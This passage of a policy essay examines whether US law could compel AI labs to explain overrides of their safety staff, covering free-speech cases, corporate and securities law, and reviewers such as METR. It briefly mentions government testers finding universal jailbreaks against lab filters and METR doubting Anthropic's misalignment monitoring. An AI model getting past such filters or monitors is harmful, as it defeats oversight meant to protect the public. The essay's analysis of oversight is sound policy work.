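The lenient test for commercial disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. The state disciplined him, partly for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part, holding that a state can require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what he is selling if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or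 unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as informing shoppers where their meat comes from.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to extend this test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap abortions. Five justices found that the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and that abortion was a controversial subject.

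The most difficult precedent for a duty to give reasons is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law made large social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about each. California argued that this was transparency about a product. The judges thought it forced companies to take a position on sensitive political questions, so they applied strict scrutiny and blocked those parts of the law. California dropped them in a settlement the next year.

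Weeks before *X Corp.*, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked another Californian rule, which required online businesses to report on how their products might expose children to harmful content and how they would reduce the danger. The businesses had to give these reports only to the attorney general, on request, but the judges still treated them as compelled opinions. So a state can't avoid the problem by having labs send their reasons to a regulator.

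### Is an override a fact or an opinion?

A statement about an override contains both facts and opinions. In the hypothetical release with the leaky filter, the failure rate, the company's limit and the delay the safety group wanted are facts, but the chief executive's belief that the remaining risk was acceptable is an opinion on a question that divides experts. Scientific disagreement mattered to the Ninth Circuit in 2023, when it blocked a mandatory cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators doubted that the chemical causes cancer.

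California could reply that it wasn't telling the company what to think, only requiring it to report the reason its chief executive already had for overruling the safety group. That is a decent argument, but it failed to justify requiring X to report on its moderation policies, which were also its own.

Courts have already considered a duty to give reasons. Florida required platforms to send users a "thorough rationale" for every post they removed, with damages of up to $100,000 a claim. A federal appeals court blocked this requirement in 2022 as unduly burdensome, because platforms remove millions of posts. Another appeals court upheld a milder Texas requirement. In 2024 the Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider, and indicated that they should ask whether having to give explanations unduly burdened the platforms' expression. A lab that wrote two memos a year would have a much weaker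 argument that the duty was burdensome, and releasing a model is less obviously a form of expression than choosing which posts to carry.

The most relevant current case is a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI to block California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The same reasoning could apply to safety objections, since a hospital choosing a model might want to know that its maker's own testers had objected to the release.

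Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026). The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 but had not ruled ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California told the judges that transparency is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group that might have been expected to side with xAI, urged the judges to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

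Even a clear win for California would settle only part of the question, because a list of datasets is more factual than an explanation of why a risk was worth taking. In a climate reporting case, also in November, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360, *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). A company can largely measure the first kind of information, while the second takes far more estimation and judgment. Other differences between the rules may explain the split, but a lab's lawyers would certainly cite the ruling against a requirement to publish reasons.

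The legal case for requiring labs to publish reasons is weakest for models that a company uses only internally, where labs could also most easily hide an override. Bernal's reasoning depends on customers who need information about a product, and nobody outside the company buys an internal model. A state would therefore have to defend the duty as a safety measure, perhaps under strict scrutiny.

A careful legislature would put the facts and the reasons in separate clauses. The first could require the company to publish the test result, the recommendation and the decision. The second could require it to explain the decision in its own words, without a list of official categories to address. If a court struck down the second clause, the first would stay in force, so readers would still learn that leadership had overruled its safety group. Most companies would then want to explain themselves.

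The First Amendment doesn't restrict the European Union, which already asks for "reasons for proceeding" in its code, or a company that adopts the duty voluntarily. It also doesn't protect a company that lies to its customers about what it has done.

### Would a state law survive Congress?

Congress can override state law, and it has come under pressure to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI companies to disclose information. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York was still preparing to enforce its own in November 2026.

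Proposals to replace state rules with federal ones are a more direct threat. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that its wording seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous releases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's record in a public reply but accepted that it could have handled the draft better.

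A federal bill like this could override a California duty to give reasons even if that duty survived in court. It could also create a better duty, since a single federal rule would spare labs from writing slightly different statements for each state. The effect would depend largely on whether Congress displaced all state rules on frontier AI or only those that conflicted with its own.

### Secrets and redactions

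xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property. The law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, the company told the court, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The argument has some basis. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that the government may owe compensation if it publishes them after promising not to. But it also held that Monsanto couldn't complain about data it had submitted when the rules already allowed disclosure.

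Most reasons for an override, such as that a rival already sells a comparable model, wouldn't reveal a trade secret. A company would have better grounds to hide how it trained a filter, how much computing power it was about to use, or what it planned to launch next. It should also hide anything that would help someone repeat an attack that worked in testing. Even a failure rate helps attackers a little, since at 4% they can expect to succeed about once in 25 attempts. The company might reasonably withhold the rate until engineers had repaired the filter.

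In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose giving the public high-level or redacted summaries, and giving regulators and trusted outsiders the sensitive details through secure channels. Some details could become public after a short delay. They admit that no arrangement can fully protect a company whose practices look bad, but argue that such a company is still better off finding out early.

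A summary can mislead without containing anything false. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic had some justification for its wording, because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader who saw only the public sentence would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

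Anthropic and METR have since agreed on a useful safeguard that let METR tell readers that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A law could require the same disclosures for overrides, so that a company couldn't delete the basis for its reasons without disclosing it.

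### What shareholders could do with a signed statement

Company law would give a lab's directors mixed incentives to put their reasons in writing. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith. The courts rarely second-guess a decision that turned out badly. A memo recording the objection, the alternatives and the answer would be strong evidence that the directors had informed themselves.

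Directors also have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. They can be personally liable if they make no real effort to monitor the company's main risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings. For years shareholders almost never won such cases. But in 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead over Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had given customers listeria in 2015. Three people died. Managers had seen repeated signs of contamination, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety.

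An AI company whose board never heard about safety objections would look much like Blue Bell. Reporting every override to the board would largely fix that problem, but it would also create a record of warnings that shareholders could cite if the directors did nothing about a pattern of overrides. One reasoned override would almost never be enough to hold directors liable, because shareholders must prove bad faith. Delaware courts also treat *Caremark* mainly as a duty to prevent lawbreaking, not to avoid risky business. A release that broke SB 53 would therefore expose directors to much more legal risk than one that was legal but rash.

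Securities law covers what companies tell investors. Its basic rules against fraud apply even to private share sales, such as OpenAI's. Anthropic came under more of the law in autumn 2026, when it filed registration documents to sell shares to the public. The reasoning in *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about a pharmacy company, applies well to overrides. Omnicare had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if it leaves out facts about its basis, and gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but doesn't mention that its lawyers advised otherwise. She added that the company wouldn't have to mention a single junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved.

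A lab might already be breaking the law if it told investors that it considered a model's risks acceptable but didn't disclose that its whole safety group had advised against the release. Failing to disclose one tester's unease probably wouldn't be illegal. Investors would also have to show that the undisclosed objection mattered to them as investors, which is easier for a model that brings in a third of a company's revenue than for a minor update.

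But securities law also gives labs a reason to stay silent. Courts dismiss claims based on vague phrases such as "we take safety seriously", and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence isn't fraud under the main antifraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading. Under these rules, a lab therefore takes the least legal risk by publishing nothing about an override. If it had to publish reasons, shareholders could cite any specific statement in a lawsuit after the share price fell, so the lab would be tempted to write boilerplate. Congress could reduce that temptation by protecting specific, honest statements of reasons from investor lawsuits, provided that the company had disclosed the objection.

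### Four possible reviewers

Shareholders sue over money, usually after something has gone wrong, so somebody else would have to judge whether the reasons were good. The main candidates are a court, a regulator, a committee of the company's board and an outside evaluator such as METR.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Low; relies on experts for each side | Months or years | High | Could order changes if a law allowed it |
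| Regulator | Depends on whom it can hire | Perhaps weeks | Fairly high, but open to lobbying and politics | Could demand answers, fine or restrict |
| Board committee | Mixed; depends on management for facts | Days | Limited | Can stop a release |
| Outside evaluator | High | Two to eleven weeks in recent METR work | Depends on the terms of access | Only publicity |

Governments can find the necessary expertise. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their filters. The testers found several ways to get past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work for almost any request, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. But the officials who can penalise a lab under SB 53 work for California's attorney general and are mostly lawyers.

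Outside evaluators can work quickly if the question is narrow. METR (2026) had ten business days to test the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and Anthropic published the summary in the system card. The broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took over eleven weeks, about 15 interviews and the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A company that releases a model every six weeks would launch at least one more before such a study finished.

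METR's independence is harder to assess. It takes no payment from Anthropic for these studies, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the longer one. Anthropic could edit the Opus 5.5 summary before METR signed off on it. The terms improved in October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six staff members' risk analysis. It can still redact confidential information.

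Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. In Gyges' view, METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

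The complaint about authority is convincing. The one about social ties is also fair, but the problem is hard to fix quickly because few people understand these systems well and most of them know each other. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and for now a reviewer who has one will often lack enough of the other. A regulator could use METR's knowledge without relying on its goodwill by hiring evaluators itself, guaranteeing their access by law and keeping the power to act on their findings.

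### Right answer, wrong reasons

METR's work on Anthropic is the best guide to what such a review might look like. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophes caused by misaligned models "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from several kinds of misalignment.

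On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

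METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

A regulator judging a release on that report would approve it if the only question were whether the risk was low. Under *Chenery*, though, the regulator couldn't uphold the decision on METR's better reason, and would send it back for Anthropic to explain. Anthropic could answer that its first claim was also about what the models could do. Courts sometimes uphold a decision that has one sound reason among several bad ones, but only if it's clear that the decision would have been the same for that reason alone.

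The difference matters because a risk kept low by good safeguards may stay low as models improve, while one that is low because the models aren't capable enough could rise with the next release. A company that relied on the wrong reason might not notice that the risk had risen.

An earlier review fits *Chenery* even better. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A court would refuse to consider most of that later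 evidence, since Anthropic couldn't have relied on it at the time.

Anthropic planned to revise the report after METR's criticism. It had done much the same in March, when METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage dated February 11 and received a new version 20 days later, on March 3. These were in effect voluntary remands, and they took weeks, while courts take years. None of them concerned an override, though, and a company is probably more willing to correct a survey than to reopen an argument with its own safety staff.

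### When the reasons are weak

A reviewer who finds the reasons inadequate could respond in several ways:

1. Publish the criticism next to the company's statement.
2. Send the statement back and require a better one within, say, ten business days, with the model still on sale.
3. Fine the company, if it gave a false reason or left out the objection.
4. Restrict the model to vetted customers until the company gives an adequate answer.
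5. Halt the release.

METR's reviews are a good argument against going straight to the last step, where weak reasons would automatically halt a release. In both May and October, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion. An automatic halt would have forced Anthropic to withdraw models that METR considered low-risk.

When an agency explains a rule badly, judges sometimes send it back but leave it in force while the agency fixes the explanation. Since *Allied-Signal*, a 1993 case about nuclear licence fees, the federal appeals court in Washington has decided whether to do this by considering how serious the flaw is, including how likely the agency is to be able to fix it, and how much disruption suspending the rule would cause. The same test would suit AI releases. If a company hadn't answered an objection about a minor weakness in a filter, the model could stay available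 while the company took ten days to respond. If the company couldn't explain why it had ignored evidence that a model helped novices make a biological weapon, a regulator should restrict access before reviewing any new explanation.

Models with downloadable weights need a different rule, because a regulator can't restrict them after release. A reviewer would have to see the reasons before then, and a company should expect to wait for the reviewer's answer.

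### Does any reviewer know enough?

Labs can object that an outsider who has read a memo shouldn't second-guess people who have worked on the model for months. There is some scientific support for this objection. Ziosi and colleagues find little stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risks. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), writing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence, and publish as much of it as possible, than certify that a company's argument is sound.

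However, the company faces the same uncertainty. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, had an eleven-month gap that nobody had noticed earlier. Deferring to the company's experts also wouldn't mean deferring to a chief executive who had just overruled them.

A reviewer also doesn't need to know the right answer to find a bad reason. METR could notice that a blank survey response wasn't a "no" without solving alignment. A statement about an override should be easier to check than a claim that catastrophic risk is low, because it concerns one release, one objection and a few test results. A reviewer could check whether the figures are right, whether the company answered its staff's objection, and whether it considered the narrower release they proposed. A company could pass all these checks and still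 be wrong about the danger, so a favourable review shouldn't count as proof that a model is safe.

Nobody knows how consistently reviewers would apply even these simple checks. The justices split five to four over whether an agency had said enough about seatbelts, a much better understood technology. Before gaining any power to stop a release, a regulator could measure consistency by sending the same statements to two panels that couldn't confer. If each panel rejected half of the statements and the two agreed on only about half, they would be agreeing no more often than chance.
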